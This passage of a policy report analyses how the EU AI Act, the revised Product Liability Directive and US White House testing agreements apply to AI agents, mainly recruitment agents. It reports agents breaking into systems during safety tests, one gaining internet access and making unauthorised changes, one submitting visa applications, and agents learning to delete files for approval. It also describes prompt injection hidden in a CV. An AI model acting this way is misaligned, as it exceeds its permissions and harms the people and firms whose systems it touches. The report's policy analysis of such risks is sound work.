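The Omnibus helps a little. Article 25(4), as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The firm could use this to ask for notice of updates, or for a version of the model that stays fixed. How much it gets will depend on its bargaining power, and a small software firm has little against a frontier laboratory. Suppliers of free and open-source tools do not need such an agreement, but this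 exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may therefore need written agreements with firms it does not know.

After the sale, the firm must keep collecting data on how the agent performs. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers of hiring tools three months to use them before the duty begins. The firm cannot easily tell whether its agent disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing candidates' ethnicity, which data protection law normally forbids it to process. The new Article 4a permits this when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic data, would be good enough. The firm must delete the data afterwards. The supermarket chain may use the same exception, but it has no duty to check for bias.

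### Reporting a discriminatory ranking

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Commission's 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Even when a person makes the final choice, the AI indirectly causes the harm if the employer considers only applications that passed the AI's check.

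The Commission reads the reporting duty more narrowly than the Act's definition suggests. A breach would be reportable only if it significantly interfered with fundamental rights on a large scale. If the agent unfairly ranked one woman 21st, the firm would probably not have to report it, but it would have to report a tendency to mark women down across hundreds of vacancies. An individual case matters mainly as evidence of such a tendency, and the firm may never hear of it if others in the chain do not pass on complaints.

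The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, or ten days if someone has died. It has only two days if the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If the software firm and the chain are both Dutch, and the agent has marked women down for jobs in Belgium and Germany, the two-day deadline could apply. Unlike the deadlines for models, these are in the law itself.

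The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule is easy to break with an agent, because an engineer's natural response would be to rewrite the agent's instructions or clear its memory, and either could destroy the evidence. The laboratory might also retire the model version that produced the rankings.

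The deleted photographs from the earlier example are harder to classify. Under the draft guidance, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and permanence also counts. The loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is an odd test for family photographs. The Commission does not explain whether computer files are property.

### Who checks the agent before it is sold

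The software firm can do the conformity assessment for its hiring agent itself. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can need an outside body to assess them, as a recital to the Omnibus confirms. The firm checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the agent.

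Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and it can work well when a detailed technical standard specifies what to measure. Most of the standards for AI are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. Until they finish, the firm must decide for itself how accurate its system needs to be.

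If the laboratory signed the Code of Practice, its model may therefore get more independent scrutiny than the agent that uses it to rank people, even though the agent is what affects their careers. The supermarket chain could ask for an independent audit in its contract, and a large customer would probably get one.

If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider does not have to repeat the assessment for changes it planned and documented in the original one. A provider could therefore define in advance what its agent may learn from recruiters' feedback, but it could hardly do the same for a model update it cannot foresee.

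### The dates, and agents sold before them

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the standards and many national authorities were not ready.

Mayer Brown explains that the high-risk rules will cover systems already in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A single earlier sale exempts later copies of the same design, so a firm that sells one copy of its agent in November 2027 can still sell that design in 2029 without any of the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

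This exemption is generous, but agents may not benefit from it for long. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, stresses how often AI systems change, and moving the agent to a new model would probably count as a significant change. The exemption also gives firms a reason to delay improvements, including safety improvements, that would trigger the full set of duties.

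### A general assistant told to screen applicants

Now suppose the supermarket chain doesn't buy a hiring agent, and a store manager instead pastes 40 CVs into a general assistant and asks for the best five.

Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on how its provider presents it. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that markets an assistant as useful for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. The assistant would then be high-risk, and its provider would have all the duties described above. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs. Applied as written, the draft would make nearly every general assistant now on sale high-risk, unless providers rewrite their marketing.

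If the provider has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, its duties can pass to the chain under Article 25, because the chain has changed the assistant's purpose. This makes sense if the chain regularly uses the assistant to screen applicants, but much less sense if one manager does so once, because that manager will not write technical documentation. The Act does not make clear whether a single request changes a system's purpose, and the Commission is still preparing its guidelines on Article 25.

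The chain could also have a provider's duties but no help in meeting them, because the assistant's maker need not hand over documentation if it clearly ruled out such uses. Article 25(4) seems to conflict with this exemption, since it requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies an AI system used in it. The guidelines will have to explain how the two fit together.

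### A hiring agent that starts managing staff

The chain might instead connect the software firm's hiring agent to the staff rota and have it recommend which employees to promote or dismiss. Hiring and recommending promotions or dismissals are both high-risk uses, so the chain has not turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

The chain has probably become the provider anyway. Under the Act, a substantial modification includes an unplanned change to a system that alters the purpose its original provider assessed. New instructions and a link to the rota look like such a change. The argument is weaker if the chain leaves the agent unchanged and only gives it employees' CVs instead of applicants'. Even then, the chain would breach its duties as a deployer by ignoring the instructions for use.

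### An agent made by the model's own developer

If the laboratory itself sells the hiring agent, the AI Office alone oversees the laboratory's compliance, because the Omnibus makes no exception for hiring. The Office has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Until December 2027, however, it can enforce only the bans and the lighter duties against a hiring agent.

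After that, the laboratory would send its incident reports to the AI Office. The Office can also inspect premises in the EU, appoint independent auditors and order the laboratory to explain its system. The national authority would still supervise the supermarket chain, so a complaint about a biased ranking could need two investigations, one into whether the laboratory made proper oversight possible and another into whether the chain exercised it. A national authority that suspects the laboratory of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

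The AI Office also has sole charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms, whoever made the model. LinkedIn is one of these platforms, so the Office would have charge of a recruiting agent built into LinkedIn, but not an outside agent that only searches it. The Omnibus says that the Office shall have adequate resources, but it does not guarantee the money, because this is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure".

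### Are the existing rules enough?

The argument for leaving the law unchanged is strongest from the applicant's point of view. An unfair ranking can keep her from getting a job whether it came from an agent or a simple scoring program, and a law based on a system's purpose treats the two alike. The Commission also considers the boundary between agents and other AI blurry, so a legal definition of agents might mostly lead firms to design systems that fall outside it. Laws other than the AI Act also apply. Steptoe lists data protection, cybersecurity, consumer and liability law, among others, and describes agents as "already subject to extensive regulation".

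Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, argue for oversight at the point where agents are coordinated. A variation on the example shows why. Suppose the chain buys a searching agent, a ranking agent and a scheduling agent from three different firms, and uses a coordinating program to pass candidates from one to the next. The first agent favours people with detailed online profiles, the second rewards recent activity, and the third drops those who are slow to reply. If people with caring duties pass each stage at 80% of the rate of other candidates, they pass all three at about 51% of the others' rate (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Yet each firm could test its own agent and find a fairly modest gap.

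The draft rule on linked agents is a good start because it would make the combination a high-risk system, but it does not specify who must test the combination. The supermarket chain is probably the provider, because it put the combined system into service for its own recruitment, but it knows the least about how the three agents work. The Commission could help without a new law by explaining in its Article 25 guidelines that whoever sets up the coordination must test the whole system and keep a joint log.

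Agents that coordinate without anyone arranging it are a harder problem. A candidate may have her own agent that rewrites her CV for each vacancy. The draft guidelines leave such tools outside the high-risk category because the candidate controls them. If her agent works out through repeated applications which phrases the ranking agent rewards, the two agents will influence who gets the job, although no company configured them to do so. OpenAI's agents on DseWiki showed that agents can find somewhere to share information even when nobody has set up a place for them.

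The rule on linked agents does not apply here, because it depends on what someone intended the combined system to do. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight areas the annex already covers. Parliament and the member states would have to amend the law to create a duty that applies to coordination itself, whatever the agents are doing.

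## The EU Product Liability Directive and damage done by an agent

The AI Act lets regulators fine a company but does not compensate people harmed by the company's AI. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for them to sue for negligence and other kinds of fault. Courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of a job applicant discriminated against by a recruitment system.

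On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". JD Vance, the US vice-president, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Some lawmakers also worried that it overlapped with the new product liability rules. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* recounts that the German politician Axel Voss shared this concern but thought those rules left enough loopholes to justify a second law. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

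The European Union did pass *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December in the original text. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

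### Software as a product

Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The new Directive counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. Its recitals name AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. The recruitment agent is therefore a product, and the software firm is its manufacturer, even if the supermarket chain only subscribes to the agent.

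Information is not a product under the Directive, so the content of an e-book is not covered. The maker of a chatbot that gave dangerous advice might argue that the advice was also only information. This argument would not work for an agent that deletes a file, because the damage comes from running the software, not from somebody reading its output.

eco's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2025), a submission by a German internet industry association, complains that the terms "software" and "AI" have no definition. That could matter in borderline cases, but hardly for an agent that a company sells commercially.

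### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so a recruitment agent that overlooks good candidates may be a poor product without being defective. A warning is not enough to make a dangerous product safe, so the software firm could not protect itself by stating in the manual that the agent sometimes deletes files.

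Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after its sale affects its safety. Suppose the agent gradually learns to delete more because recruiters approve whenever it leaves a folder tidy. The firm cannot defend itself by saying that the agent did not do this when it was sold. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise reads the Directive as covering defects that arise from learning.

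Poor cybersecurity can also be a defect. If a rival hid instructions in a CV that made the agent erase other candidates' files, the rival's part in the damage would not reduce the firm's liability. The victim would still have to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Since nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, the dispute would probably be about whether the firm should have let an agent that reads strangers' documents delete anything.

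Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software, updates or connected services within their control, or to a lack of updates needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for an online agent usually means as long as anyone uses the agent.

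A major update, or continuous learning, can also count as a substantial modification, which makes the agent legally a new product. This restarts the ten-year period after which claims expire. It could also bring an agent first sold in November 2026 under the new rules.

### Obtaining evidence and proving a defect

The claimant bears the burden of proof, but the applicant whose photographs disappeared has none of the agent's logs. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the firm to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the agent's instructions, a record of the tools it called, and any tests of how it handles files. The court can also require the firm to present this material in a form she can understand.

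German business groups object to these disclosure rules. DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement by the country's chambers of industry and commerce, argues that they contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and invite speculative requests for evidence. Another group, eco, fears that they will expose trade secrets. The Directive addresses both concerns by requiring claimants to present a plausible case first and letting courts restrict who sees confidential documents. Without disclosure, a victim would have little chance of proving anything about an agent that runs on someone else's servers.

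Several presumptions also help claimants, though the manufacturer can rebut each of them:

| What the claimant must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence it had to disclose | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | A defect |
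| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption may well be the most useful in AI cases. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works.

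The second presumption depends on a breach of safety law. The recitals give the example of a product without legally required logging. A breach of the AI Act's logging rule for high-risk systems could help the applicant, but only once the rule takes effect in December 2027. Even then, the firm could argue that the AI Act's rules on hiring tools exist to prevent unfair decisions, not the loss of photographs. Breaking the voluntary Code of Practice would not trigger the presumption, although a court might consider the Code when deciding how much safety people can expect from a model.

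A manufacturer can also use a state-of-the-art defence if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence would probably fail for an agent that deletes the wrong files, because developers already know about this danger. It might succeed for a kind of coordination between agents that nobody had ever observed. But under recital 32, manufacturers should remain liable for that kind of unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to reconcile the defence with the recital. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, asks whether the reform creates liability for such undiscoverable risks.

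### A family's photographs and a company's database

Suppose the software firm first sells its agent in Germany in January 2027. In March, the agent deletes the applicant's family photographs, and a specialist charges her €1,200 to recover them.

She can claim because she is a natural person and the photographs were not for professional use. She doesn't need a contract with the firm, and no contract term can limit her rights. Under the old rules, she would have borne the first €500 of any property damage, but Januschewsky notes that the new ones abolish this deduction. If she had a free backup, she would have no material loss to claim for. The firm might argue that she was careless to share a link that let visitors delete files, and the court could then reduce her compensation.

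If the photographs can't be recovered, she could win the case and still receive very little, because family photographs have almost no market value and compensation for distress depends on national law. The firm could also argue that the certificates in the same folder are excluded, since they are for job applications and the Directive doesn't cover data used even partly for professional purposes. The Directive does cover physical property with mixed uses, such as a laptop she used for both work and family life.

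Suppose the same agent erases the supermarket chain's database of past applicants, and rebuilding it costs €200,000. The chain has no claim under the Directive, both because it is a company and because it used the data for professional purposes. A self-employed recruiter who lost the same kind of data would be a natural person but would still have no claim, because the data were for professional use. If the chain also loses sales because it cannot fill vacancies, the Directive does not cover that loss either, because it is purely economic.

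The chain must therefore rely on its contract with the software firm, which may well cap the damages. This is reasonable for a large company that can negotiate and buy insurance, but a small shop that accepts standard terms is not in a much stronger position than a consumer.

A single deletion can cause some losses that the directive covers and others that it does not. If an agent wiped the servers of a photo storage company, the company could not claim compensation under the directive, but its private customers arguably could, each for their own photographs. An insurer that had compensated those customers could take over their claims.

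The Directive also covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. A woman whom the agent unfairly ranked 21st would therefore have to sue under other laws, without the help the AI Liability Directive was meant to provide.

### The laboratory as maker of a component

Under the directive, a component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A frontier model that the agent reaches over the internet seems to fit this description. If so, the laboratory that developed the model is liable alongside the software firm when a defect in the model made the agent defective. The firm is responsible for the whole agent, including the model it built in.

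If the firm had clearly told the model never to delete applicants' files and it deleted them anyway, the model may be defective. If the firm gave the agent a deletion tool with no confirmation step, the laboratory could argue that the defect came from the agent's design, a defence open to component makers.

If both contributed, they are jointly and severally liable, so the applicant can demand the full €1,200 from either. Whichever company pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law. Like the AI Act, the Directive has no formula for dividing the loss, but the applicant need not wait while the companies argue. Joint liability also protects her if the software firm goes bankrupt, provided she can show that the model was defective.

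A contract between the companies cannot reduce the injured person's claim, but it may determine which company bears the cost. The Directive lets a small software supplier and the manufacturer of the finished product agree that the manufacturer will not recover money from the supplier. This could protect a start-up that supplies the agent's calendar tool. A frontier laboratory is too large to use this rule, but it might still seek similar terms under national law, and a small software firm would find them hard to refuse.

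Most frontier laboratories are outside the EU. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, a victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The AI Act requires foreign model developers to appoint a representative in the EU, and that representative could become liable for a defective model.

If the software firm builds on a free and open-source model developed and supplied outside any commercial activity, the model's developer is exempt and the firm alone is liable. The exemption is less likely to protect a company that publishes a model as part of its business.

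Liability is harder to assess for tools that the customer adds. The firm would not automatically be responsible for a faulty file manager that the supermarket chain attached, because a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. But the agent itself could still be defective if it used an ordinary file manager recklessly, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products. If the chain changed the agent's purpose and made it more dangerous, the chain could become a manufacturer itself.

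### Actions that the agent had permission to take

The software firm could argue that the agent did only what it was allowed to do, since the applicant's link and the agent's own tools both permitted deletion. This defence is weak because the test under the Directive is what safety the public is entitled to expect, and people do not expect a recruitment agent to destroy what it has been given to read.

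The user's instructions matter more. If a recruiter told the agent to delete a named folder, saw a list of its contents and confirmed, the agent would not be defective merely because the recruiter had chosen the wrong folder. The result is less clear if the recruiter told it to "clear out anything irrelevant". The firm could call the deletion a reasonable interpretation, and the victim could reply that a safe agent would have asked first or moved the files to a recycle bin. A recycle bin is familiar and cheap to add, so a court could reasonably expect one.

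It is also unclear how many mistakes the law tolerates. If the agent wrongly deletes files once in every 100,000 tasks and customers run two million tasks a month, about 20 people would lose files each month. The firm might point out that human assistants make more mistakes, but the Directive sets no acceptable error rate. If one victim proved the agent defective, the others might benefit, because a court can find a product defective when it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule suits software well, since every customer may be using the same version.

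*Trustworthy Agentic AI* predicts that defects will be difficult to prove in complex systems that adapt. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts will have to decide when software errors justify compensation.

### Strangers harmed during a test

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The Directive does not cover this year's break-ins, which happened before it applied, and as a company, Hugging Face could not claim under it anyway. If a laboratory's unreleased agents overwrote somebody's hobby wiki in 2027 and no copy existed, the owner would have suffered a loss the Directive covers, but the laboratory might have a complete defence, however reckless its test was.

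The owner's best argument would be that the laboratory had put the agent into service, which means using an unsold product for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes companies that make products for their own use. A laboratory whose engineers in Paris used the agent for their daily work would probably have put it into service. It is much less clear that a safety evaluation counts as use, or that an agent running on American servers is in use in the EU when it edits a German website.

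The laboratory would at least have to prove its defence, which would be harder if the model was already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently was on sale when it took part in the Hugging Face breach, but the laboratory could argue that a version with its safeguards switched off was a different product.

### Claims left to national law

People and companies can still bring other claims under national law, including for negligence and breach of contract. These remain the main options for companies that lose data, people who suffer discrimination, and people harmed by an unreleased agent. They also matter for claims against the supermarket chain, because the Directive does not make a company liable merely for using a defective product. The applicant might argue that the chain was negligent in giving an agent access to her folder without checking what it could delete.

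In a negligence case, however, she could not use the Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions. She would have to show what a careful employer would have done, and there is little case law on this for AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes borrowing from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and suggests that liability could fall on those who design, deploy and supervise agents. It also suggests a higher standard of care for agents built for a particular field, so a recruitment agent would have to handle candidates' files more carefully than a general assistant doing the same job.

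The Directive expressly covers AI systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that no major jurisdiction has legislated directly on liability for agents' actions, and that existing law applies only by analogy, with inconsistent results. That is a fair description of negligence law but too strong for the Directive.

### Which countries have passed the new rules

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

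Germany has since transposed the directive. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and it was published on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, with no government bill before parliament.

The national laws should be very similar, because member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the Directive allows it, but Reed Smith found some differences. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the state-of-the-art defence, whereas Germany keeps it for most products. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also seem to make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult, which the Directive does not clearly permit.

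In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to seek compensation from the state. A family in Spain might therefore have to argue about whether an agent is a product, while a family in Germany could go straight to whether it was defective.

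## White House agreements on pre-release testing and outside audits

No US federal law requires a company to let outsiders test a frontier model before release or to hire an auditor. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Donald Trump continues to oppose new legislation on AI safety. In 2026 the White House therefore asked the largest developers to accept outside testing and audits voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June set up a review for models that are unusually good at hacking. In an accord of 29 September, six companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls.

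### Testing by agreement before the June order

The government was already testing models with their developers' agreement. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. By the end of that year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that several more companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes.

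Under such an agreement, CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot delay a release. Its influence therefore depends on whether people trust its judgement, and an Associated Press story from November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), raises a doubt about that. The story says that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. CAISSI is apparently CAISI under a new name, since Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If the White House both negotiates with the developers and supervises the people who test their models, the testers may find it harder to publish an unwelcome result.

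### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find very complicated software weaknesses and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of these weaknesses, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). An attacker with such a model could break into systems much faster than before, but a defender who had it first could fix the weaknesses. The June order is meant to give defenders that early access.

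The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of the government's electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

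The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the departments to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of the standards institute that CAISI belongs to. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a draft from May left the Secretary out of the consultation.

Testing what a model can do is arguably a better way to measure danger than the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. But a developer can calculate its training operations in advance, while it cannot know whether its model will cross a secret capability threshold. Nobody outside the government can check whether the NSA treats two companies alike. The order partly addresses developers' uncertainty by letting them ask about a model while it is still under development, and officials may share their assessments. The benchmark also covers only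 cyber capability, so making it easier to build a biological weapon would not alone make a model a covered frontier model.

### Thirty days of access

A designation does not oblige the developer to do anything. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The aim is to help operators of critical infrastructure. The order elsewhere mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

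Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April. The government could have it from 30 January. From 1 March, the banks would have a month to repair their software before any criminal could use the model. A new Treasury-led clearinghouse is meant to coordinate how weaknesses are found and repairs distributed.

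The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR. Thirty days is probably plenty for the government to run a benchmark, but it is often far too short for hospitals and local utilities to update old systems.

The order gives officials no power to act on what they find. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. If the NSA concluded a model was too dangerous to release, the government could ask the developer to wait, but it would need another law to require it. The clause does not bind Congress or remove powers that agencies already have. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), thinks the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

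The order mentions AI agents only once, where it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to obtain data unlawfully. This provision is plainly aimed at criminals and is of little help when an agent breaks into a company during a safety test without being asked to.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration said it did not plan to publish the framework. The public knows about it mainly from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026) brings their accounts together in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

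By these accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "a risk to national security." A mixed group of administration officials runs the review, not a single agency. Companies should submit a model that is nearly ready to launch, not a version from partway through training.

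Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate picture of the product but leaves little time to change anything. It also misses dangers that arise earlier in development. For example, OpenAI never intended to release IM1, so it had no launch date from which to count back 30 days.

Under one reported provision, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and the company limits its own employees' access. If that is right, the company could not freely use the model for its own engineering while the government was examining it. The restriction would last only a month, though, and would apply only to models the company had chosen to submit.

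The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nolan points out that this leaves out the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that most worry US officials. Chinese developers were unlikely to submit their models to the NSA anyway, but the exclusion also affects American companies. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved, while others may benefit from fewer obstacles.

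Critics on both sides of the regulation debate object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both criticisms have merit, though the classified benchmark has to be secret because publishing the test questions would spoil them and might help attackers. There seems to be much less reason to keep the definition of a covered model or the list of who gets early access secret.

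In September, a White House official told Curi that the companies understand what the framework requires, adding, "These people are not 12-year-olds" (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). But a hospital cannot learn much from that statement about whether the government has reviewed the model behind its new software.

### Four promises in the September accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader agreement on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are evidently two names for the same two-page document, since the signatories and the four points match. Meta signed it despite having refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Microsoft and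 Amazon, which both signed the Code, did not sign this agreement.

The companies first promise internal controls. During training and deployment, they should monitor what a model can do and whether it follows human intentions. They should monitor risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and give the responsible staff enough authority to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

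The wording on hacking reflects incidents over the summer. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had unexpectedly gained internet access during a security test, exploited a weakness in another company's service and made unauthorised changes there. Nolan reports that Irregular, the firm that had built Anthropic's faulty test environments, had also misconfigured Meta's. The point about authority is also apt, because the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball.

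A separate internal team must then check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator must also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors must oversee the whole arrangement and receive reports from everyone involved. Banks and other large companies organise their financial checks in much the same way.

Suppose one of the controls is that no test environment may connect to the internet. The engineers who build the environments block the connection, and the internal team checks a sample of them by trying to get out. The outside auditor repeats some of these attempts and reviews how the company dealt with earlier failures. The committee hears about both the internal checks and the audit, and can demand changes. Done properly, this might have prevented the break-ins by Claude models.

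The accord goes further than the AI Act in covering training as well as deployment, so it applies to a model like IM1 regardless of when the model reaches the market. It also addresses agents' behavior more directly than the June order does, because it concerns models entering systems they should not enter, whatever their benchmark scores. It would do less for the job applicant whose photographs an agent deleted, because the agent had permission to delete them and its maker is not a signatory.

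### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

The accord had no dates. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, was responsible for setting them. It became active in October after one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products.

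The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. These categories are broader than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because a jailbreak need not harm anybody. OpenAI's posts on DseWiki might well have qualified. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

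At that meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

On 3 December, the Force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

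| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

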